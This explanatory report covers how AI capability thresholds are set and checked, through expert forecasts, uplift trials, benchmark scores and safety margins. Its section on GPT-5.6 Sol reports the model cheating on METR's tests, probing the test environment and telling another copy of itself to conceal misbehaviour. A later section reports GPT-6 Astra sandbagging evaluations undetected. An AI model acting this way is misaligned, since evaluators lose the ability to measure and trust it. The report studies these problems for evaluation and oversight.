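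Participants then saw each other's estimates and had five minutes of moderated discussion in two groups. They did not have to agree. The discussion was meant to expose misunderstandings and bring out evidence that only one person had. Afterwards, each person had two and a half minutes to revise their estimate. On the easiest puzzle, one participant moved from 75% to 30%, while the other two in the group stayed at about 25%. The published table includes no reasons for either figure, so readers can't tell whether this person had misread the question, heard a good argument or given in.

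Finally, the researchers averaged the revised estimates. With models from early 2025, the criminals' chance of success rose from 25% to between 30% and 35%. With a model that could solve the hardest puzzles, it rose to between 40% and 65%.

The two groups disagreed considerably. On the second puzzle, the final estimates were between 35% and 45% in one group and 27% or 28% in the other. The first group thought that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that solved hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second thought that puzzles are tidy and isolated, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few people know how to use a model well for it. This disagreement is probably the most useful result of the study, but the combined average of about 36% hides it. An experiment that measured how much models help people with realistic work could resolve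 the disagreement, but asking more experts the same question would not.

In the team's later, longer study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine experts estimated in two rounds all the parameters of a ransomware attack. Their estimates spread further apart as the benchmark tasks became harder, and varied much more for open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. This variation matters because a threshold can depend heavily on the assumed number of attacks, as in the fraud example. The researchers advised against using their exact figures for decisions.

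### Combining the estimates

Both studies used a modified form of the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In the classic version, experts answer privately, and a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and the reasons for unusual ones. The experts then revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers settle. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. But experts can move their estimates towards the middle because they dislike standing out, which makes the panel look more certain without adding evidence. A study with three rounds typically takes three or four months.

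Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the expert sees a 90% chance that the truth lies between the low and the high. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain the truth about 18 times. An expert whose ranges contain it 17 times will get much more weight than one whose ranges contain it only nine times. The score also rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can capture the truth by giving very wide ones. The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' distributions, and may give the worst performers no weight.

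Weighting experts by their performance on test questions makes sense if those questions resemble the real one, which is difficult to arrange for an unprecedented attack. Weighting also doesn't always change the result much. In a study of melting ice sheets that used Cooke's method, Lorenz and Fritz found that the performance-weighted median for 2050 under high warming was close to the equally weighted median.

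Simple averaging gives everyone equal weight and needs no test questions. But the analyst still has to choose an average, and this can decide the outcome. Suppose a regulator will accept at most a 0.5% yearly chance of some disaster. Five experts estimate the chance if a company releases a new model:

| Expert | Estimated yearly chance |
|---|---|
| A | 0.01% |
| B | 0.05% |
| C | 0.1% |
| D | 0.5% |
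| E | 5% |
| **Mean** | **1.13%** |
| **Median** | **0.1%** |

A regulator using the mean, which is more than twice the limit, would block the release or require more safeguards, while one using the median, which is a fifth of the limit, could let it go ahead. Without expert E, the mean would be about 0.17%, so one expert's estimate determines the result.

A good argument for the mean is that, if each expert is equally likely to be right, there is a one in five chance that the risk is 5%, which alone adds one percentage point to the expected risk. The argument for the median is that one careless answer cannot move it far. In the malware study, the first estimates for the easiest puzzle had a mean of 35% and a median of 28%, because one participant answered 75%. After that participant revised their answer, both were about 28%.

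However, the median in the table would still be 0.1% if experts D and E both thought that disaster was almost certain. This is a drawback when the harm is catastrophic. A regulator should at least find out why expert E is so worried. It should also choose the averaging rule before anyone sees the estimates, or a company could argue for whichever rule allowed it to release its system.

### Forecasting biological risk

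Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, used expert judgement to answer a question close to the one a threshold-setter faces. They asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments), to estimate the chance that human activity would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants then repeated the estimate assuming that AI had reached various capabilities, and with safeguards in place. The table shows some of the experts' median estimates, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

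| Assumption | Chance of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

An AI that matches the virologists' score adds 1.2 percentage points to the risk, or at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. If a regulator allowed AI to add only half a point, the capability threshold would have to be below that score. The safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the added risk in the influenza scenario. They include protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, and laws requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. Part of the reduction depends on those laws, so a developer could not attribute all of it to its own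 filters.

The difference between 0.3% and 1.5% is also not necessarily the risk that this one ability would cause, which a regulator would need to know to set a threshold on it. Participants had to assume that AI had matched the virologists by early 2026, and if it had, it had probably improved in other ways too. An expert might give 1.5% partly because of those other improvements.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

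A later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, tested 77 people's forecasts against a laboratory experiment. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic tasks in molecular biology. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models from summer 2025. The forecasters predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

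| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, although they knew most about laboratory work. This is some evidence for choosing or weighting people by their forecasting record as well as their specialism, but it is weak because there were only 17 virologists and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. The experiment also provides little evidence about later models.

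In the two studies, forecasters expected a model to take longer than it did to do well on a written test, and overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. Because these errors run in opposite directions, a regulator can't correct expert estimates simply by raising or lowering them all.

The risk estimates in the two studies are also hard to reconcile. The median expert in the first study estimated a 1.5% risk if AI met a condition that it had already met by the time of the second survey. Yet the median forecast for 2028 in the second survey was only 0.3%, even though its definition also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The participants were different, so the estimates don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that people may react more strongly to a capability they are asked to imagine than to the same capability once it exists. If so, thresholds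 based on conditional forecasts could be too strict.

### Weak points

Rare catastrophes offer few chances to check an estimate. The probability of going 50 years without an epidemic of this kind would be 86% if the yearly chance were 0.3% and 47% if it were 1.5%, so even such a long period without one would not settle which estimate is right.

Researchers can instead score people on related questions whose answers can be checked. Parry and colleagues did this with 12 questions and identified the 15 most accurate forecasters. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. Their accuracy does not show that 0.18% is closer to the truth, because predicting how novices perform in a laboratory is very different from predicting whether anyone will start an epidemic. After learning the experiment's results, 30 of the 65 people who took a second survey left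 their risk forecast unchanged. The middle half of the original 77 participants' forecasts had ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

Experts can also agree because they share an assumption. If the malware study had included only one of its two groups, the results would have looked much more certain. Everyone in the study also started from the same 25% baseline, so an error in that figure could have affected every answer. Organisers can recruit people from different fields and run separate groups, as Murray and colleagues did, but they cannot easily detect an assumption that the whole field shares.

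Secrecy makes this worse because some of the best evidence about who is attempting an attack, and what is stopping them, is probably classified or too dangerous to publish. Experts with access to it may give better estimates, but they cannot explain their reasons to the rest of the panel, which defeats much of the purpose of discussion. A separate panel with security clearance could estimate those parts and publish only its ranges, but others would have to trust estimates they could not check.

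Small ambiguities in wording can have large effects. In the malware study, some participants were unsure whether "can solve" meant once or consistently. The later procedure defined it as succeeding more than nine times out of ten. Participants also said they felt pressure to raise their estimates with each puzzle because the researchers presented the puzzles in order of difficulty.

Lorenz and Fritz found a clearer example when they repeated the ransomware elicitation with language models in place of human experts. The briefing stated that 30% of victims paid a ransom and that those who paid gave $550,000. The question was about the $550,000 figure, but most of the simulated experts started from $165,000, the average across all victims. After the researchers clarified the wording, one of the two models gave estimates within 6% of the human median. People could easily make the same mistake,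 and the average of their estimates would not reveal it.

AI progress can also make a panel's estimates outdated before it finishes. Experts may need up to a month of part-time work to complete one risk model, and there is rarely money to bring them back when a better AI system appears. Lorenz and Fritz see panels simulated by language models as a way to update estimates cheaply. In their tests, the language models predicted AI systems' scores on security benchmarks well, but their stated ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Their estimates differed most from human ones for distant projections and open-ended counts. Simulated experts also tend to share assumptions. Giving one model different professional backgrounds changed its estimates less than switching to another model. Simulated panels seem useful for finding ambiguous questions and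 deciding when to reconvene the human experts, but they are a weak basis for setting a threshold.

### The case for stating the judgement

Supporters of elicitation reply that a company which avoids numbers still relies on judgement. Executives deciding whether a model provides "meaningful uplift" also face few relevant events, shared assumptions and an ambiguous question, but nobody outside the company can see what they assumed. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* supports using numbers because they show the overall uncertainty and the premises on which experts disagree.

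This is a strong argument for writing judgements down, but it does not show that the resulting numbers are accurate enough to base a release decision on. A published figure can also do harm if people quote the median and omit the range.

Outsiders can contest an estimate only if they can see how the panel reached it. The organisers should publish the exact questions, the briefing material and the baseline, with the source of each figure. They should also describe how they chose the experts, what interests the experts had, and how many people declined, left or had their answers excluded. They should publish each person's first and revised estimates anonymously, with ranges and reasons, so that others can recalculate the result using a different averaging method. If they used test questions, they should publish the scores. If they must withhold something for security, they should identify the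 affected estimates. They should also give the date and name the developments that would require a new panel, such as a model passing a test that the experts had expected it to fail for years.

Murray and colleagues published their question, the anonymous estimates and many of the reasons for them, so Lorenz and Fritz could rerun the study a year later with simulated experts and compare the answers. They found only one other cybersecurity elicitation with enough published detail to do the same.

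## Measuring whether a model has reached a threshold

Experts' forecasts often depend on a condition, such as a model matching virologists on a written test. The developer of a new model must find out whether it meets that condition. Few thresholds name a test, so the developer first needs an assessment framework. The framework specifies the skills the harmful scenario requires, the proxy tests for those skills, the scores that count as a warning, and how to turn the results into one decision.

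### From a sentence to a set of tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biological thresholds found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all used versions of the same threshold. A model crosses it if it helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat significantly more than other available resources would. The brief acknowledges that each company must judge how much help counts as significant.

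Before choosing a test, a developer has to decide what to compare the model with and how much time and money to assume attackers have. In May 2025 OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with the research and tools that were public at the time. Anthropic also assumed that attackers had funding and up to a year, so an experiment that gave volunteers one afternoon would measure something quite different from what its threshold described.

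The next step is to list the skills to test. The Forum suggests checking whether a model is much better than other resources at five things: reasoning about possible threats as an expert would, helping to acquire materials and equipment, helping with design and troubleshooting, helping with release, and carrying out biological research by itself. The list comes from a risk model and covers points where an attempt would otherwise be likely to fail.

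Different proxy tests suit different skills. Question sets and sample laboratory tasks can show what a model knows and how much research it can do alone. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, is good for examining its scientific reasoning. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who don't, so they suit troubleshooting and other practical help. The link between all of these tests and the threshold is imperfect. For example, someone who can answer questions about a procedure may still be unable to carry it out.

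The developer then sets cut-off scores. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic set scores at which it would call performance "notable" on its automated tests for known weapons. The cut-off was 0.80 on two long planning tasks in virology. On a set of virology questions with images, it was 0.221, the average score of human experts. The expert average has a clear meaning, but it describes experts answering questions, while the threshold concerns novices doing laboratory work. The 0.80 is harder to interpret, because a reader can't tell how much more likely a novice would be to succeed with a model that scores 0.81 than with one that scores 0.79.

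Combining the results is the least developed step. A serious failure at one of the five skills keeps the model below the threshold if a novice needs all five and can get help with them only from the model, but it matters much less if the novice could hire someone to do that part. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to judge several kinds of evidence together, but admits that it is still unclear which combination would be enough. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes this judgement. A person can allow for a flawed test when a formula could not, but relying on judgement also means that no score commits the company to a particular decision.

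### What each kind of test can show

Developers usually begin with automated tests, which are cheap enough to repeat on several versions of a model. These tests are most useful for ruling a capability out. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model is over the threshold. They give it a fairly easy test that 95% of models over the threshold and 60% of models below it would pass. If the model fails, the chance that it is over the threshold drops to about 5%, and the evaluators might reasonably stop there. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 40%, because so many models below the threshold also pass.

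A model's failure on a capability test is reassuring only if the testers elicited its capabilities well. With poor prompts or missing tools, perhaps only 60% of models over the threshold would pass, along with 40% of those below it. If 30% of the models tested were over the threshold, a model that failed would still have a 22% chance of being over it, which is too high to ignore.

When a model passes the easy tests, developers ask experts to assess it. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means using it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers rare insights that a world-leading expert could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert,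 and a third gave it 0. With so few experts, the result depends heavily on who takes part and how they use the model.

Experts can find the limits of a model's knowledge, but a threshold for novices concerns what novices can do with the model. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors forward, so an expert may get more out of the model than a novice would. But experts may also underrate the model's value to novices, because they already know much of what it tells them.

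An uplift study directly measures how much a model helps people with a task. Researchers assign people at random to work with or without the model, so that any large difference in success probably comes from the model. These studies are slow and expensive, and developers often run small ones. Anthropic's chemical study for Mythos 5 had seven chemists with the model and three with only the internet. One unusually good or bad chemist in the smaller group could have changed the result greatly.

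### The 2026 laboratory trial

The largest public study of this kind is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the experiment whose results Parry and colleagues had asked forecasters to predict. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals to reach but no instructions for reaching them.

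The three tasks in the core sequence were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together they stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured their abilities rather than the effectiveness of their safeguards. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The success rates of 5.2% with language models and 6.6% without came from only four of 77 people and five of 76. A difference of one person is almost no evidence of whether the models helped. There were some signs that they did. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, although chance could plausibly explain this gap. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and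 on 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models succeeded.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that people with a language model were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval ranges from a reduction in success of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

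Whether that is reassuring depends on the threshold. If a regulator had defined significant help as tripling a novice's chance of success at a typical task, the trial would be fairly good evidence that these models fell short, but it couldn't settle the question if the threshold were a doubling. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% on the core sequence. With the much lower rate they found, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference even if the models had doubled the odds of success.

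The participants may also have got less from the models than a determined attacker would. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, but 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and the groups with and without access both rated YouTube their most helpful resource. The trial also left out acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn that the result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

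All the models in the trial are now out of date. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in the last few weeks, and the paper appeared six months after the trial ended. In 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 within three months. At that pace, the results of an eight-week trial will nearly always cover models that developers have already replaced. The trial's figure of 1.42 is therefore a poor guide to how much today's models would help a novice.

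Other parts of the trial remain useful for setting thresholds. Researchers could use the 6.6% success rate without language models as a baseline for later models if they repeated the experiment under the same conditions. In the trial, the models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells, but often gave them incorrect sequences and the wrong reagents for assembling DNA. A developer can cheaply check whether a new model still makes those mistakes. If it doesn't, that is a reason to pay for another trial.

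The results also help researchers interpret cheaper written tests. Language models were already beating experts on some of these tests in biology, yet novices using the models made modest progress at best. A high score on those tests is therefore weak evidence that a model has crossed a threshold for helping novices. Researchers would have to recheck this with newer models, which may be more useful in a laboratory even if their written scores hardly change.

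### Saturated tests and weak elicitation

A test is saturated when models do so well that it no longer separates them. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had saturated many concrete tests. It also reports that Anthropic's February 2026 policy put less weight on scores that rule a capability in or out. The problem also appears in three later models' results on the automated tests for known weapons.

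| Test | Notable score | Mythos 5 (June) | Opus 5 (July) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First virology planning task | Above 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.802 | 0.81 |
| Second virology planning task | Above 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.872 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Getting past DNA-order screening | 10 of 10 pathogens | 2 | 7 | 1 |

All three models scored more than twice the expert average on the questions with images. Small differences between their scores mean little. When Anthropic updated this test in September, Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order although neither model had changed.

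A score can also fall without any loss of ability. Anthropic attributed Mythos 5's score of 0.77 on the first planning task to shorter answers, which often left out small steps that earned marks. A company that treated 0.80 as a strict limit would have recorded a failure, which would probably have been misleading.

The last test in the table examines whether a model can design DNA that gets past synthesis companies' screening. Anthropic plans to drop the test because the scores may not indicate whether the designs would work biologically. Anthropic also changed the test's "high concern" level. In July, a model reached it by evading all the screening methods for at least one pathogen. In September, a model had to meet all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens on every method. Dropping a poor proxy is sensible, but unless the developer replaces it, more of the decision depends on judgement.

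Weak elicitation remains a problem even when evaluators have full access to the model. Developers often test a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic found that this version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. It also suspects that some of the weaknesses its red-teamers reported were more pronounced in this version than in the final model, and says this modestly reduces its confidence.

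A model's score also depends on how much time and computation it gets. In one test, models had up to two hours and one million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) to analyse measurements of RNA sequences and then design better sequences. A second version allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, and models could also study eight earlier attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in the second version. An attacker with plenty of money would not stop at the smaller allowance, so evaluators should keep raising it until the score levels off.

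### Tests as targets, and the case of GPT-5.6 Sol

A test score becomes much less informative if a developer trains the model on similar problems, which can raise the score without making the model much better at the underlying work. Keeping the questions secret helps. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, used unpublished sequences for the RNA test, so models could not have learned the answers in training. A developer that would rather stay below a threshold is tempted to stop improving its prompts once the model gets a low score.

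A model can also get a good score without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a person, rather than how long the model runs, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes. METR's set has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

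METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's ability depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

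| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a regulator had set a threshold at 50 hours, Sol would have been below it under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, and above it if cheating attempts were counted as successes or discarded. Each rule is defensible but has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that steals the answer might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. A developer could at least choose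 the rule before testing, so that nobody could pick the most convenient figure afterwards.

METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, but it still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The conclusion is plausible, but this evidence is weaker than a direct measurement because the scores came from the developer and a model can depart from the trend. For the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could support its finding of low risk with a time horizon of 162 minutes (range 75 to 350).

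METR also saw Sol reason about the test environment. If a model can tell that it is being tested, evaluators can't assume that it will behave the same way in use. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed this behaviour, because it suggested that the company would also notice worse. The reassurance seems limited, since obvious cheating is much easier to catch than careful cheating. METR would worry more if it saw much less misbehaviour in future models, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It argues that ruling this out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't get in an ordinary pre-release test.

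### How Anthropic judged its two biological levels

Anthropic sets two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers replacing the rare specialist needed to make new ones. Its approach to CB-1 developed from its testing of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached a comparable level in an earlier version of its policy, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards for that level.

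By June 2026, Anthropic was treating any model as strong as Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless compelling evidence showed otherwise. The company still finds it hard to be fully confident that any model has crossed this threshold. That uncertainty now matters less because Anthropic has already built the safeguards and can apply them to each new model even if the tests are inconclusive.

The upper level is harder, because crossing it would call for wider protection that restricts legitimate research. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for previous models. The strongest evidence that it had crossed came from an exercise in protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to develop a strategy.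 Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders thought the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

If the model really erased the specialists' advantage, it came close to what CB-2 describes. But with only six teams, non-specialists would take the top two places by chance one time in five, even if specialist knowledge made no difference. All six teams had the model, so only the graders' estimates indicate what anyone could have done without it. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise for Mythos 5.1, with five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. Together, the two exercises suggest that the model greatly narrows the gap between specialists and non-specialists on this task, but they don't show whether it would do so for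 the whole process of making a weapon.

Anthropic gave most weight to the weaknesses that experts had found in Mythos 5. The model rarely produced ideas they considered new, tended to overcomplicate designs, and recovered poorly when they pointed out its errors. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, and all the plans had critical gaps. These are good reasons to think it could not replace a leading specialist in every area. Still, Anthropic thought it might now do so in a few areas, and could probably increase an expert team's chances of making a new weapon.

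That last finding might have counted for more under an earlier wording of the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it had focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" until Anthropic changed the focus to whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification, and the new wording is more specific, but a model that makes expert teams more likely to succeed seems closer to meeting the old one. Before declaring the threshold crossed, Anthropic added safeguards to the public version of Mythos 5 that send requests for advanced biological research to a weaker model.

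The decision about Claude Opus 5 in July relied on less evidence. Anthropic ran only automated tests because it judged that the model did not advance beyond Mythos 5 and that human studies were unnecessary. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on those tests, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic ranked it lower partly because of an experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its single run. An early version of Opus 5 failed to complete the job in two runs, and in several instances of such work it spent hours on unnecessary checks. Anthropic then gave Opus 5 the same biological safeguards as the older Opus 4.8, without the extra restrictions on Mythos 5.

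Anthropic may well have been right, since finishing a long project is closer to what CB-2 describes than answering a short test. But three runs are weak evidence for skipping the human studies. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, thezvi had agreed with its release in *Claude Opus 4.6* but warned that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and was not on track to judge Opus 5 reliably. The later decision shows how much the company was relying on judgement by then, though it doesn't prove that the process gave a wrong answer.

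Anthropic brought the experts back for Mythos 5.1 and again found that the model fell short of CB-2. It cited, among other reasons, the model's poor strategic judgement and its tendency to misrepresent findings in the scientific literature, which only someone familiar with the field would catch. It also reported that no expert had yet rated any model at the level of a world-leading expert. That rating closely matches the wording of CB-2, so Anthropic could use it as a cut-off by stating in advance how many experts would have to give it, and for which parts of the work.

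## Safety margins and decisions under uncertainty

A developer often has to decide what to do with a model before it knows whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can set a safety margin, which is the distance between the capability level at which it acts and the higher level it believes to be dangerous. It can also decide beforehand how probable a crossing must be before it adds safeguards. How well either method works depends on what the developer is unsure about.

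### What developers are unsure about

Developers are unsure what a model can do now. More testing reduces this uncertainty, especially with better elicitation, although OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats test results as only a lower bound on ability. Extra tests help less if a model can hide its ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Astra did this in experiments where researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, so the result doesn't show that it would do so unprompted. But if a model did, repeating the same tests would make its score more precise without correcting it.

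Developers are uncertain how capable a model must be before serious harm becomes likely. Tests of the model can't settle this, because the answer also depends on the attackers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, lists some open questions about chemical and biological weapons: how long someone would need access to a model to get significant help, how many people might try, and whether the route to a weapon would become more or less complex. Experiments with volunteers could help answer the first question, but not the second.

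Testing can remove some of the uncertainty about safeguards. In one set of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests used attacks OpenAI already knew about, and real attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once in 20 attempts. In practice, attempts are not independent, and an attacker would also have to get past separate filters and account monitoring, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

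The speed of progress is the hardest of these to learn from tests. Repeated testing shows how fast ability has grown, which is a reasonable guide to the next few months but can't rule out a sudden jump. In November 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, was below its High level for cybersecurity, and predicted that models would cross it "in the near future". Three months later the company was treating a new model as High. The forecast was good, but too vague to show when the safeguards had to be ready.

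The European Union's Code of Practice requires developers to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the margin should allow for improvements in a model after its assessment, weak elicitation, and people bypassing or disabling safeguards. These examples omit uncertainty about the capability level at which a model becomes dangerous, which may well be the largest uncertainty. Ziosi and colleagues also found that developers often apply their thresholds without any margin.

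### Calculating a margin

Suppose a developer believes that a model becomes dangerous when its ability reaches 100 on some scale. Measured ability doubles every four months, and the developer tests the model every three months. Three months is three-quarters of a doubling period, so ability can grow by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.68, between tests. The developer also thinks that true ability may be up to 1.5 times the measured figure, because weak elicitation could hide part of it.

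Multiplying the two factors gives about 2.52, so the developer should act when measured ability reaches 100 ÷ 2.52, or about 40. This is the early warning threshold, set below the dangerous level so that the developer can act in time.

A model that scores 39 falls just short of the early warning threshold. Its true ability could already be 58.5 and could grow to about 98 by the next test, which is still below the dangerous level. If the developer instead waited for a score of 100, a model scoring 99 might have a true ability of almost 150 and could reach 250 before the next test.

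| Change to the example | Total allowance | Early warning threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.52 | 40 |
| Tests every month | 1.78 | 56 |
| Tests every six months | 4.24 | 24 |
| Ability doubles every three months | 3.00 | 33 |
| True ability up to twice the measured figure | 3.36 | 30 |
| Safeguards take two months to build after the warning | 3.57 | 28 |

More frequent tests let the developer use a smaller margin, so spending money on testing can save money on premature safeguards. Uncertainty about the level at which harm becomes likely can lower the threshold. If that level might be 70, the threshold in the original example falls from 40 to 28.

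The calculation requires a scale on which doubling is meaningful. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly can't double its score. The length of task that a model can complete is a more suitable measure, at least while the available tasks are long enough to test it. If a model became dangerous when it could do tasks that take people 40 hours, the developer would act when it could do tasks that take about 16 hours. The example also assumes smooth growth, but a new model may be far better than the last. Testing partly trained versions gives some protection against such jumps.

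### Early warnings in practice

The last row of the table reflects the main reason developers give for setting thresholds in advance. The Frontier Model Forum argues that some safeguards against weapons and advanced cyberattacks may take significant resources and preparation time, so a developer that waits until a model is dangerous to start building them may not have them ready in time.

Anthropic's policy in 2025 expressed its safety margin in words. It required stricter safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" one. A model could therefore trigger the safeguards without having crossed a threshold. The policy did not specify how far below was sufficient, so an outsider could not calculate the equivalent of the 40 in the example. Anthropic also divided its testing into a preliminary assessment and a comprehensive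 one. A first check that takes little work makes frequent testing practical, and the table shows why frequent testing is valuable.

OpenAI used "canary thresholds" for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding useful flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do so at scale or avoid discovery. OpenAI matched each skill with a test. Models had to solve professional-level security puzzles, exploit real flaws in web applications, and attack a simulated network. OpenAI considered success on all three tests necessary for the High level but not proof of it, partly because the simulated network had no defenders who might notice and interrupt the attack.

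Requiring a model to pass all three tests reduces false alarms, but it also makes the warning less sensitive. If each test independently caught 90% of the models that were really at the High level, only 73% of those models would pass all three. A developer that wanted an early warning could respond after two passes and wait for the third before making a formal finding.

The EU Code requires developers to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life and a full risk assessment just before they put it on the market, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The lighter evaluations shorten the gap between tests, which matters because staff may use a model inside the company for months before its release. OpenAI's first warning about Astra, for instance, came while the model was still in development.

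### A rule for deciding when to act

Even after testing and applying a safety margin, a developer is left with a probability, p, that the model has crossed the threshold. Let C be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless, and let L be the loss from missing a crossing, which is the harm the safeguards would have prevented minus their cost.

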